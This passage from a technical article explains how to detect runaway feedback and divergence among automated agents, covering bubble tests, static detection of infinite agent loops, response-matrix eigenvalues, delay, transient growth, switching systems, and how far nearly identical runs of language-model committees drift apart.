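Here y(t) is the recorded value, Δy(t) is its change since the round before, α is a constant, the ψ terms allow for the after-effects of recent changes, and ε(t) is noise. The coefficient to watch is β:

- If β is 0, the next change doesn't depend on the current level, as in a random walk.
- If β is negative, high values tend to fall back.
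- If β is positive, the series tends to rise faster the higher it gets.

In the fly-book loop, each change is 0.2684 times the previous price, so β is the loop gain minus 1. This holds only for the prices themselves. Their logarithms rise by a constant 0.238 per round, so for them β is zero and α accounts for all the growth. An engineer who takes logarithms first, as analysts of stock prices often do, removes the pattern that the test is supposed to find.

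The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. Economists call this a right-tailed unit-root test. "Unit root" refers to the random walk, where each value carries over into the next with a coefficient of exactly 1. "Right-tailed" means only large positive statistics count as evidence.

An explosive episode may occupy a small part of a long run, and a climb followed by a crash can look like an ordinary return to normal. Phillips and colleagues therefore repeat the regression on many overlapping windows:

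1. Fix an end point. Try every start point that leaves at least a minimum number of observations, and keep the largest statistic.
2. Move the end point forward and repeat. If the largest statistic overall exceeds a critical value, the run contains an explosive episode.
3. To date an episode, use a critical value for each end point. The episode starts where the statistic from step 1 first exceeds that value and ends where it falls below it again, after a minimum duration that screens out brief blips.

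The critical values come from simulated random walks. With 400 observations and a minimum window of 40, the largest statistic exceeds 2.21 in 5% of simulations. An earlier version of the test, which always started its windows at the first observation, has a critical value of only 1.50, because a large statistic is less likely to arise by chance when there are fewer windows. But the extra windows help detect more episodes. In monthly data for the American S&P 500 stock index from 1871 to 2010, the newer test found the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the dot-com boom and the subprime crisis, while the earlier version found only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis. The detected crashes suggest that the direction of an episode needs a separate check.

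The test is slow to detect a fast loop because it must first fill a minimum window of observations. *Rational Bubbles* (Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola, 2023) gives the recommended minimum as a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of a run with T observations, which is 19 observations for a run of 100. If a log began with a $100 book in the fly-book loop, the price would pass $7,000 before that first window was full.

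### What the test assumes

The basic test assumes that the noise terms are independent and have constant variance. Agents that react to a rising price will probably break this assumption, since a 1% error is $1 when the price is $100 and $100 when it is $10,000. Skrobotov (2023), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, reports that breaks or trends in volatility often cause false detections in the older version of the test. One remedy is the wild bootstrap. The analyst multiplies each recorded change by a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1, adds up the results to make an artificial run, and repeats this many times. These runs are volatile at the same times as the real one but have no explosive growth, so they supply better critical values. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, instead adapt the test to persistent changes in volatility and use separate thresholds for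 the start and end of an episode. Short spikes are another source of error, according to *Bubble Detection with Application to Green Bubbles* (2025).

The random walk must also have almost no steady upward drift. Caravello and colleagues simulated bubble-free stock prices with dividend growth that varied around a positive average. The critical values were meant to give false alarms in 5% of runs, but the test found an explosive episode in 10% of runs of 100 observations and in 26% of runs of 800. Dating the episodes is even less reliable. When they applied 5% critical values at each successive end point, over 70% of artificial series with no explosive growth contained at least one false episode. Calibration can reduce such errors.

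Fundamentals, such as the dividends that justify a share price, are a harder problem. Phillips and colleagues infer a bubble from explosive prices only if the fundamentals are no more explosive than a random walk. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where this condition fails. A new technology temporarily speeds up dividend growth, and investors include the expected gains in the price beforehand. The simulation had no bubble, but the test detected one in 93% of samples using log prices with the trend removed, and in 100% using the ratio of price to dividend.

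Results from real data depend heavily on this assumption. Chen and colleagues estimated the contribution of technology from productivity, investment and patents and subtracted it from stock prices. They then found no explosive growth left in the 2020–2025 rally in AI stocks as a whole, although Tesla and Apple still showed some. Sarkar and Wells allowed for changing volatility but subtracted nothing from prices, and reported strong bubbles in Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC. Neither result is conclusive. A boom can itself raise investment and patenting, so the subtraction may remove part of a real bubble, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

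For automated agents, the fundamentals are the inputs that come from outside the loop, such as customers' tickets or the wholesale cost of a book. If the number of tickets doubles every day after a faulty update, the test will correctly detect explosive growth, even if the agents aren't reacting to each other.

### Reading the code instead

A trace records one run, while the code determines which runs are possible. If a program stops every conversation after 50 turns, "never more than 50 turns" is true of all its runs, including unrecorded ones. An engineer can therefore look for missing limits in the code before anything goes wrong.

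IAL-Scan, the tool presented in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, automates this search. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The tool reads Python programs built on any of eight agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for building agents. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the code into a common list of facts, including loops, retries, calls to models and tools, additions to stored messages, limits and exits. Many agent loops don't look like loops in the source code, because the framework passes control from one agent to another behind the scenes, so the tool includes models of how each framework does this.
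2. It connects these facts in a graph and looks for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. It keeps a group only if the program can reach it and it contains agent actions, costly calls or growing state.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole feedback path. A cap on the turns of an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. Nor does an exit that depends on what the model writes.
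4. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews ambiguous cases and can remove them from the list, but can't add any.

One of the loops it found is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Logs of ordinary use might show only an occasional retry, which would meet none of the growth conditions above.

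Across 6,549 repositories, the tool reported 74 loops. Two reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. They confirmed a loop by finding a repeated path without an effective limit in the code, without having to see the program run forever. The six false alarms were loops with limits that the tool failed to recognise, such as a framework's default cap of three iterations. Only 14 of the 68 were conversations between several agents without a turn limit. Most of the others involved retries or repeated tool calls.

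The 91.9% also comes from the best of three runs. The first three steps produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the language model's reviews varied, so the final lists contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. Precision in the weakest run was about 86%.

Much less is known about the loops that IAL-Scan misses. Its developers had a coding agent and a plain language model search the same code, then checked 239 places that only these two had flagged. Seven were real failures, but the check covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate, leaving 6,285 unexamined. The coding agent had found only 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and the plain model 23, so some loops probably escaped all three methods. A table in the paper lists zero missed failures for IAL-Scan, but only because it counts just the tool's own confirmed findings as failures.

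Inspection also requires that one person be able to read all the code that forms the loop. In the book-price case, each seller's program only had to read a price and set another. Amazon's page and the competitor's software completed the loop, so neither program needed to contain one. The exchange between Ash and Flux similarly passed through Discord, and their software, OpenClaw, isn't among the eight supported frameworks.

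By design, IAL-Scan does not report loops that have a limit but make no progress. If two agents with a limit of 50 turns spend all 50 restating the same plan, the tool reports nothing because the limit covers the loop. The code is the same whether or not turn 40 adds anything to turn 39, since that depends on text that doesn't exist until the program runs. Catching this failure requires a trace and a deadline, such as "never more than 20 rounds without a closed ticket."

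## Predicting growth and oscillation from how agents respond to one another

Anyone who knew the two booksellers' pricing rules could have predicted the price spiral by calculating the loop gain. When there are more agents, or nobody has written down their rules, an engineer can measure how strongly each agent reacts to the others and do a similar calculation. This doesn't require access to the code or a run that has already gone wrong.

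### Building a response matrix

The response matrix is a table of how much each agent's next output changes when each other agent's output changes slightly. An engineer can build one in four steps:

1. Start all the agents from an ordinary situation and record what each one does next.
2. Start again from the same situation, but change one agent's output by a small amount h before any agent reads it.
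3. Record every agent's next output, subtract the value from step 1 and divide by h. This gives one column of the matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other agents.

We assume for now that both booksellers update their prices at the same moment. The matrix then contains their two multipliers, with zeros elsewhere because neither seller reacts to its own last price.

| | Profnath's price rises by 1 | Bordeebook's price rises by 1 |
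|---|---|---|
| Change in profnath's next price | 0 | 0.9983 |
| Change in bordeebook's next price | 1.270589 | 0 |

Language-model agents are harder to measure because they don't always respond in the same way to the same input. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) studies them in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. Their decisions vary even when demand and stocks are identical. An engineer therefore has to repeat each nudge and average the results. If an agent's orders vary with a standard deviation of σ, then n runs with the nudge and n without it give an entry with a standard error of

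σ × √(2/n) / h

With σ = 5 and a nudge of 10 units, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 runs of each kind. A larger nudge needs fewer runs, but the agent may respond to it differently.

### What the eigenvalues predict

Let d(t) be the list of all agents' deviations from their normal outputs at step t, and R the response matrix. The linear model is

d(t + 1) = R × d(t)

An eigenvector of R is a pattern of deviations that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For most matrices, any deviation is a sum of these patterns, and each step multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. If it is below 1, every pattern shrinks and the deviation eventually dies out. If it is above 1, at least one pattern grows, and almost any deviation contains some of that pattern.

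The booksellers' eigenvalues are the two square roots of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or plus and minus 1.126. A price change takes two steps to go from one seller to the other and back, and 1.126² is 1.268, the loop gain. If both prices start at $100 and the sellers update simultaneously, bordeebook's price goes to $127.06, $126.84, $161.17 and $160.89. The positive eigenvalue makes the price grow, and the negative one makes the steps uneven. The real sellers took turns, which changes the eigenvalues for a full round to 0 and 1.268, but prices still run away.

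Different kinds of eigenvalue leave different traces:

| Eigenvalue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 |
| −0.8 | 100 | −80 | 64 | −51 | 41 | −33 | 26 |
| Complex, size 0.8, angle 60° | 100 | 40 | −32 | −51 | −20 | 16 | 26 |

A negative eigenvalue makes the deviation change sign at every step. Complex eigenvalues produce a slower wave, whose period in steps is 360° divided by the eigenvalue's angle, or six steps here. They often arise when two agents respond to each other in opposite directions. In the insurance market that Reid and colleagues describe, extra customers lead a provider to raise its price, and a higher price drives customers away. If the first response has strength a and the second b, the eigenvalues are ±i√(ab). Their angle is 90°, so the wave repeats every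 four steps, and it grows if ab is greater than 1. For events such as trades, the corresponding number is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

A spectral radius means little if someone has fixed part of the matrix in advance. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied three agents that ran the same model, judged each other's answers and adjusted how often they used each of five reasoning strategies. Each matrix entry measures how far one agent's strategy weights moved after 20 rounds of evaluation by another, except that Liu set each agent's effect on itself to 1. The spectral radius for the fully connected group was 1.402, which Liu classes as a cascade. But with ones on the diagonal and no negative entries, the radius is at least 1 however weakly the agents affect each other. Without the diagonal it would be 0.402. Liu acknowledges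 this and treats the excess over 1 as the quantity that matters. Even so, the entries measure how far an agent moved, while a response matrix should measure how much further it would have moved if the evaluator had been slightly different.

The linear model also follows a single disturbance, while real agents keep making new errors. If an agent keeps 90% of its deviation at each step and adds a random error with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of its deviations settles at about 2.3. If it keeps 99%, the standard deviation settles at 7.1.

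Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, show that ignoring such errors can be misleading. Copies of a small language model had to update a three-field record 12 times. In the chain layout, 12 agents each made one update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined the proposals. In the mesh, agents criticised each other's proposals and voted. Parks and Alharthi calculated a spectral radius for each layout from the pattern of who reads whom, without measuring any responses. It was 1 for the chain and 10 for the other two, so the chain should have been the most stable. Over 100 trials, however, the chain had the largest total error, averaging 2,094, against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. They argue that a chain passes on every agent's small mistakes, while combining four proposals averages some of them out. They predicted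 that this would halve the error, which is fairly close to the result, as the chain's error was 1.7 times the mesh's and 1.8 times the star's.

### How delay causes oscillation

Suppose an agent keeps a warehouse at a target stock. Let x(t) be the surplus on day t. Each day the agent removes a fraction k of the surplus shown in its data, but the data are d days old:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k × x(t − d)

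The table shows an agent that tries to remove the whole surplus at once (k = 1), after the surplus has stood at 10 for several days.

| Age of the data | Day 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 days | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

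With current data, the rule removes exactly the surplus. With day-old data, the agent still sees a surplus of 10 on day 1, after already removing it, so it removes another 10. The stock then cycles every six days. With two-day-old data, the swings keep growing.

The response matrix can include a delay if the engineer adds the older values to the list of state variables. For d = 1, the list is today's surplus and yesterday's, and the matrix has rows (1, −k) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues satisfy

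λ² − λ + k = 0

When k is above 0.25, the roots of the characteristic equation are complex and have size √k. The stock then swings around its target, and the swings die out only if k is below 1. At k = 1 the roots have an angle of 60°, which is a sixth of a full turn per day, so each cycle takes six days.

For any delay d, the surplus dies out if and only if

0 < k < 2 × cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits this condition to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994), and extends it to pairs of linked variables. The upper limit for k is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.618 with two and 0.445 with three. Matsunaga's proof also gives the angle at the limit, 180° / (2d + 1) for a delay of d steps. The cycle there therefore lasts 4d + 2 steps, which is 2 steps with no delay, 6 with a delay of one step and 10 with two.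 If an agent of this kind swings steadily with a period of about ten steps, an engineer should check whether its data are two steps old.

Delay is less harmful when every response arrives equally late and no agent combines old information with new. An eigenvalue of size r then becomes r^(1/(d + 1)), which is closer to 1 but still on the same side of it. *Resilient Monitoring of Social Dynamical Systems through Collaborative Multi-Agent Networks under Latency* (2026) uses a bound of this form to check that errors in a delayed network still die out. With r = 0.9 and a delay of nine steps, a disturbance takes about 66 steps to halve instead of seven. Delay is more harmful in the warehouse example because the agent applies an outdated correction to the current stock.

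### Disturbances that grow before they fade

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that a disturbance in the linear model eventually dies out, but it may become much larger first. Consider agents A and B with this response matrix:

| | A rises by 1 | B rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's next output | 0.9 | 10 |
| Change in B's next output | 0 | 0.9 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. If somebody nudges A, the deviation shrinks by 10% per step. If somebody nudges B by 1, A's deviation after t steps is

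10 × t × 0.9^(t − 1)

A's deviation rises from 10 to 18, then 24.3, and peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. It doesn't fall below 1 until step 63, because B's deviation fades slowly and keeps adding to A's. If A has a budget or a credit limit, the peak could do lasting damage well before the deviation fades.

One-way chains are an extreme case. Suppose ten agents stand in a row, and each responds to the one before it with 1.5 times that agent's deviation. Nothing returns to the first agent, so every eigenvalue is 0. The last agent still deviates 1.5⁹, or about 38, times as much as the first.

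Road tests of adaptive cruise control have measured such growth in practice. This system adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car in front, so a line of such cars is a chain of controllers. The line is string stable if a disturbance at the front shrinks by the time it reaches the back. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. In the two-car tests, the lead car changed speed in set patterns while the test car followed under cruise control. For each test car, the team fitted a model in which acceleration depends on the gap and the difference in speed, with a sensor delay of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. They used it to calculate how identical cars would behave on a closed ring, where the last car leads the first. Small deviations grew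 for all seven cars, at both the shortest and the longest following settings. This implies that the same cars can't be string stable on a straight road.

They also tested one car model in a real line, with seven identical cars following a lead car at 50 mph on the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph, and each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car.

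Later tests also found string instability. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several, including a 2021 test of two cruise-controlled cars behind a human driver. Gunter and colleagues had left open whether cruise control might still do better than people. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) suggests that it doesn't, at least on the test tracks in Sweden and Hungary where its data were collected. The commercial systems amplified disturbances, while 87.5% of the gain estimates for manual driving were below 1.

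Language-model agents also amplify disturbances along a chain. In supply chains, a small change in customer demand often causes increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures it as the ratio of demand variability between neighbouring links, where a value above 1 means amplification. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found clear amplification in teams of identical language-model agents, although their orders varied much less than those of people in earlier studies. Sharing information along the chain reduced the variation in all four configurations.

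The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can multiply the overall size of a disturbance, as *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) explains. An engineer can detect temporary growth by calculating this value for R, R², R³ and so on. For agents A and B, it is 10.1 after one step and 38.7 at the peak. If the value for R is below 1, no disturbance can grow in overall size, even temporarily.

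Such growth can last a long time. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives an upper bound of κρᵗ on the growth after t steps, where ρ is the spectral radius and κ is large if the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, the bound stays above 1 for about 700 steps. A 100-step test could therefore end while a disturbance is still growing, making the disturbance look like a runaway.

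### Agents that switch rules

A repricer may use one rule by day and another by night, or change its rule when stock runs low. Checking each rule separately can miss growth caused by switching between them. Suppose two agents have two modes. In the first, agent 1 responds with twice agent 2's last deviation, while agent 2 returns to normal. In the second, they swap roles. The first mode's matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the second's has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both matrices have a spectral radius of 0, and either mode alone removes any deviation within two steps. But if the modes alternate, starting with the first, a deviation of 1 in agent 2 becomes 2 in agent 1, then 4 in agent 2, then 8 in agent 1.

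The right quantity here is the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth per step that any order of the matrices can produce. It is the limit, as t grows, of the largest value of

‖Aₜ × … × A₂ × A₁‖^(1/t)

where each A is one of the available matrices and ‖ ‖ measures a matrix's size. In the example it is 2.

No general method can always determine whether this number exceeds 1. In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of matrices with rational entries, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1 or whether all products of the matrices stay bounded. Both problems are undecidable even for sets of two matrices. It is also undecidable whether a system stays bounded when it switches between two matrices depending on which side of a threshold its state is on, as many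 agents do. The proof doesn't settle whether an algorithm could decide if the radius is strictly below 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that no algorithm can always tell whether the joint spectral radius is larger than 1, even for two matrices with only positive entries.

Engineers can still settle many particular cases, because Blondel and Tsitsiklis also describe how to approximate the joint spectral radius to any accuracy. A program multiplies the matrices in every possible sequence of length t. The size of the largest product, raised to the power 1/t, is an upper bound on the joint spectral radius. The largest spectral radius among the products, raised to the same power, is a lower bound. If the upper bound is below 1, no order of switching can cause lasting growth. If the lower bound is above 1, the program has found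 an order that does. Otherwise, the program tries a larger t. It can run forever only if the joint spectral radius is exactly 1, but the number of products grows quickly with t, and two modes and 20 steps already give about a million.

Testing only repeating schedules, such as day-night-day-night, can miss instability. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove that there is a pair of 2×2 matrices for which deviations die out under every repeating schedule but not under at least one schedule that never repeats.

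A system can produce a similar effect without separate modes if its response matrix changes with its state. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) describes bounded systems whose response matrix has a spectral radius below 1 at every step, but whose Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby runs separate, is positive.

### Large changes and limits

A response matrix describes small deviations from one situation. Many repricers could reasonably ignore tiny price changes to avoid constant updates. If both booksellers' software had ignored changes of less than a dollar, a nudge of 50 cents would have produced a matrix of zeros, while a nudge of $5 would have started the spiral. An engineer should repeat the measurement with nudges of several sizes and from several starting points.

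The cruise-control tests also show the risk of extrapolating from small changes. Gunter and colleagues fitted their models to speed changes of 6 mph, and the fitted model of the car in the eight-car test predicted that the last one would slow only to about 33 mph. The real car fell below 25 mph. (They also give the simulated slow-down as 21 mph, which doesn't fit with that lowest speed.)

Limits cause the opposite error, in which the linear model predicts endless growth that can't happen. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads among language-model agents. In each round, an agent drops the claim with probability δ, and each agent that holds it convinces each of its readers with probability β. While few agents hold the claim, their expected share grows per round by a factor of about

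1 − δ + β × ρ(A)

where A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. For a decentralised layout, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a group of five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) would be 4 and the factor about 2.46. Starting from a probability of 1%, the linear formula would pass 100% in the sixth round. The full model levels off because agents that already hold the claim can't adopt it again, and the fitted share ended at 98%. The linear formula is right about the early growth but can't predict where it stops.

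A limit can also turn growth into sustained oscillation. Suppose each of an agent's deviations is −1.5 times the previous one, but its software caps deviations at 10 in either direction. Starting from 1, the deviation goes −1.5, 2.25, −3.4, 5.1, −7.6, and then alternates between 10 and −10. The eigenvalue of −1.5 shows that the normal state is unstable and that the deviation changes sign at each step, but the cap alone sets the size of the final swings.

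### Guarantees from bounds alone

Sometimes an engineer doesn't know how an agent will respond but can put a bound on how strongly it responds. The small-gain theorem uses only such bounds. It assumes that each agent is input-to-state stable, meaning its deviations stay within a limit set by the size of its inputs and fade once the inputs return to normal. The engineer collects the bounds on how strongly each agent responds to each other agent in a gain matrix. If the bounds are proportional to the inputs and the effects of different agents add up, the whole network is also input-to-state stable when the gain matrix has a spectral radius below 1, as *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows.

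Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the theorem from two systems to any number and allowed bounds that aren't proportional. *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) states the condition with a function Γ in place of the gain matrix. Γ takes a list s of the agents' deviation sizes and returns the largest sizes they could cause in one another. The condition requires that Γ(s) ≥ s not hold for any s other than all zeros. In other words, the agents must not be able to all keep up any set of deviations at once by reacting to each other.

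Because the theorem uses only the sizes of responses, it covers agents that switch rules or react differently to large changes, as long as every response stays within the bounds. A disturbance can still grow temporarily. Agents A and B above meet the condition because A never affects B, yet a nudge to B grows 39-fold.

A network can fail the condition and still be stable. Suppose three agents each respond to both of the others with a strength of 0.55, and in every pair one agent moves in the same direction as its partner's deviation while the partner moves in the opposite direction to the first agent's. The response matrix has a spectral radius of 0.95, so small deviations die out. The gain matrix ignores the signs and has a spectral radius of 1.1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability.

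The theorem is most useful as a design rule. If ten agents all read each other and no response is stronger than g, the gain matrix has a spectral radius of at most 9g, so keeping g below about 0.11 keeps the radius below 1. For prices or order sizes, software around each agent can enforce this limit whatever the agent proposes. It can't enforce a comparable limit on free text, because changing one word in a message can reverse what the next agent does.

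## Measuring how fast nearly identical runs separate

A response matrix describes only one situation, and the situation changes during a run. To see whether a small difference grows over a whole run, an engineer can start two runs in nearly the same state and measure the distance between them in every round. The Lyapunov exponent summarizes those distances as a single growth rate.

### The exponent and its estimate

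Let d(t) be the distance between the two runs after t rounds. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = ln(d(t) / d(0)) / t

for a vanishingly small starting distance d(0) and a very large t. If λ is positive, the distance doubles about every ln 2 / λ rounds while it is still small. If λ is negative, the runs converge. A system has one exponent for each direction in which two states can differ. As with eigenvalues, the fastest-growing direction soon dominates, so two runs are enough to reveal the largest.

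The usual estimate of the separation rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln d(t) over a limited number of rounds, where d(t) is the difference between the runs at round t. The fit is limited because real runs are finite and the differences between them are not infinitesimal.

Two nearly identical runs can separate, grow without bound, or do both, as three simple rules show. For each rule, one run starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.2001.

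| Next value | First run after 10 rounds | Gap after 10 rounds | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 10.2 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 4x(1 − x) | 0.148 | 0.101 | ln 2, or 0.693 |
| 1.268x | 2.149 | 0.0011 | ln 1.268, or 0.237 |

Repeatedly adding 1 makes the value grow forever, but the gap between two runs never changes. The logistic map at r = 4, 4x(1 − x), keeps every value between 0 and 1 while the gap grows a thousandfold. Repeatedly multiplying by 1.268, as in the fly-book loop, makes both the value and the gap grow.

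The fly-book exponent depends on the scale, however. In log prices, both runs rise by the same amount each round, so the gap stays constant and the exponent is 0. Two runs whose prices start 1% apart stay 1% apart. An engineer should decide whether absolute or relative differences matter before calling such a loop sensitive.

The logistic map also shows why the choice of rounds matters:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
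|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0026 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The gap less than doubles between rounds 4 and 6, then grows twelvefold by round 8. Over the first ten rounds, the average growth is 0.692 per round, almost exactly the true exponent. Because the gap can never exceed 1, the same calculation over 100 rounds would give at most ln(10,000) / 100, or 0.092, even though the map is just as sensitive.

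### A procedure for agents

1. Fix the randomness. Both runs need the same random seeds, software and hardware.
2. Repeat a run without changing anything. If exact reruns differ, their distance is the noise floor, and smaller differences mean nothing.
3. Change one thing slightly at the start, and do this for many pairs of runs.
4. Choose a distance that reflects what matters. For a committee this could be the distance between preference vectors, whereas an embedding distance also reacts to wording.
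5. Average ln d(t) over the pairs and fit a line only to rounds in which the distance is above the noise floor and well below its maximum.
6. Repeat with a smaller change. If the exponent is real, a change one tenth as large delays the separation by ln 10 / λ rounds and leaves the slope the same.

In step 5, the order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. If the distance doubles every round in half of the pairs and halves in the rest, the average logarithm of the distance stays constant, but the average distance soon doubles every round because the pairs that separate account for nearly all of it.

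### Committees of language-model agents

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured separation in committees of five language-model agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy scenario with three options. The study used 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's state and the last 15 arguments, then wrote an argument and gave a preference vector over the options.

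The cleaner of their two experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor. The model always chose its most probable token, and the team fixed all other sources of randomness, so exact reruns were identical. They ran each scenario in 20 versions: the original, ten rewordings written by an AI, and nine versions that differed only in formatting. A manual check ensured that the numbers, options and constraints stayed the same. The runs still diverged in nearly all scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed.

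The other experiment used models through commercial interfaces, where users can't control the hardware. The team changed nothing and compared about 20 reruns of the same prompt at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and many users expect a setting of 0 to give nearly identical results.

To measure separation, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preference vectors in each run. D(t) is the average distance between these committee vectors over all pairs of runs, and the reported slope is that of ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20. In one health scenario, the commercial models gave these results:

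| Committee | Slope per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Different models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

The roles were a chair, who combined the arguments, and members responsible for welfare, rights, equity and security. Assigning these roles raised the slope when all five agents ran the same model and lowered it when the models differed, so diversity has no simple effect. Removing the chair's role reduced the slope in all five scenarios where the team tried it, though the reduction was clear in only two.

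These slopes are small. At its slope, the committee without roles would need 31 rounds to double the distance between its runs, and it ran for only 20. The distance is also limited because preference weights add up to 1, so two runs can be at most √2, or 1.41, apart. For 20 runs and three options, the average distance can't exceed about 0.99, which it reaches when each run puts all its weight on one option and the runs are split as evenly as possible among the three. Even at the steepest slope, the distance would take 49 rounds to grow from 0.01 to 0.99.

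A positive slope doesn't prove that the growth is exponential either. Reruns through a commercial interface can pick up new errors in every round. If these errors were independent and the agents didn't amplify them, the distance would grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A line fitted to the logarithm of that curve over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of 0.051, almost the same as for the two committees with roles. Linear growth from zero would give 0.102, slightly more than the steepest slope in the table. The commercial results therefore show that identical requests can drift apart, which matters to anyone who relies on one answer, but they don't show whether the agents amplified the errors or the errors only accumulated. Shimao and colleagues consider these reruns weaker evidence of growth from a small difference, and they don't claim to have proved chaos.

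The experiment with identical reruns avoids this problem but has another. Agents see the scenario in every round, so a reworded scenario keeps pushing the runs apart after the start. If a loop keeps only 90% of the difference between two runs each round but also receives the same small push each round, the difference still grows 3.2-fold between rounds 3 and 20 before levelling off, even though the loop dampens every disturbance. Rewording the scenario in the first round only would be a stricter test.

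Comparing discussions with one-shot judgments gives better evidence for amplification. In several of the most fragile scenarios, rewording changed the decision less often when the same agents judged once and independently. The pattern wasn't the same in every scenario. The one-shot decisions also varied, so discussion seems to magnify a sensitivity the model already has.

Shortening the agents' memory also slowed the separation. In the commercial runs, cutting the number of past arguments from 15 to 3 lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to 1 lowered it in both scenarios tested. This suggests that rereading old arguments carries differences forward. Shortening the memory didn't remove the differences in every case, and the agents could still see the table of the committee's state.

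### How a small nudge changes a transcript

A language model computes with continuous numbers but writes discrete tokens. At each step it gives every possible token a score and, at temperature 0, picks the highest. If the top two scores are 5.00 and 4.99, raising the second by 0.02 changes which token is picked, but the same increase has no effect on the choice if the scores are 5 and 2.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested this in a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, with the same small model in a committee without roles. They first checked that they could replay a discussion exactly. Then they shifted the model's internal state while it was producing one token and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. At least one changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at near-tied tokens, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a clear winner.

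Some of the displacements were as large as the internal state, so that rate doesn't describe ordinary rounding errors. With displacements of at most a tenth of that size, the text still changed in 142 of 3,840 trials with near-tied tokens, and in none with a clear winner. Pushing the state toward a tie changed the text in 43% of trials, while an equal push in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%.

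Most changed tokens had little effect on the outcome. The team took 15 discussions in which a near-tied token had changed and ran them to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four reached a different preference or decision, including three with a different final decision. The team selected these discussions because a token had already changed, so three in fifteen isn't an estimate of how often committees' decisions change in practice.

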